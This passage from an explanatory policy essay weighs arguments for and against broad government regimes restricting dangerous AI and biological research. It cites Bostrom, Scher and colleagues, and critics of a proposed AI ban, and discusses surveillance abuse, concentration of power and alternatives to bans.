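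Supporters of a broad regime doubt that governments can identify and restrict dangerous research in time. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and a blogger explaining how to use the result for mass murder, which might leave governments days or hours to react. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous, so the limits should be strict from the start. Governments can relax strict limits later, but they may have no chance to tighten limits that prove too loose. This argument is strongest for AI, where the forecast danger is large enough to justify a great loss of ordinary progress. It is weaker for unknown dangers elsewhere in science, because the surveillance Bostrom describes would protect against many of them while allowing the research to continue.

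Opponents of any such regime can cite the low risk that superforecasters expect. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, so a dangerous discovery may be less likely to lead to one than Bostrom fears. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban extreme and says their case relies on thought experiments and unexamined premises.

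A regime would also give its enforcers powers they could abuse. Bostrom warns that better surveillance could help despots put down rebellions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in tracking researchers and centralising AI chips, but they think the present race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument is much less persuasive for a regime restricting biological research, where a comparable concentration of power is unlikely.

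Governments can also reduce the danger without banning research, by screening staff in high-risk laboratories, watching for outbreaks and keeping vaccine factories ready. The better these measures work, the less danger remains for a ban to remove, but the value of the progress it suppresses stays the same.
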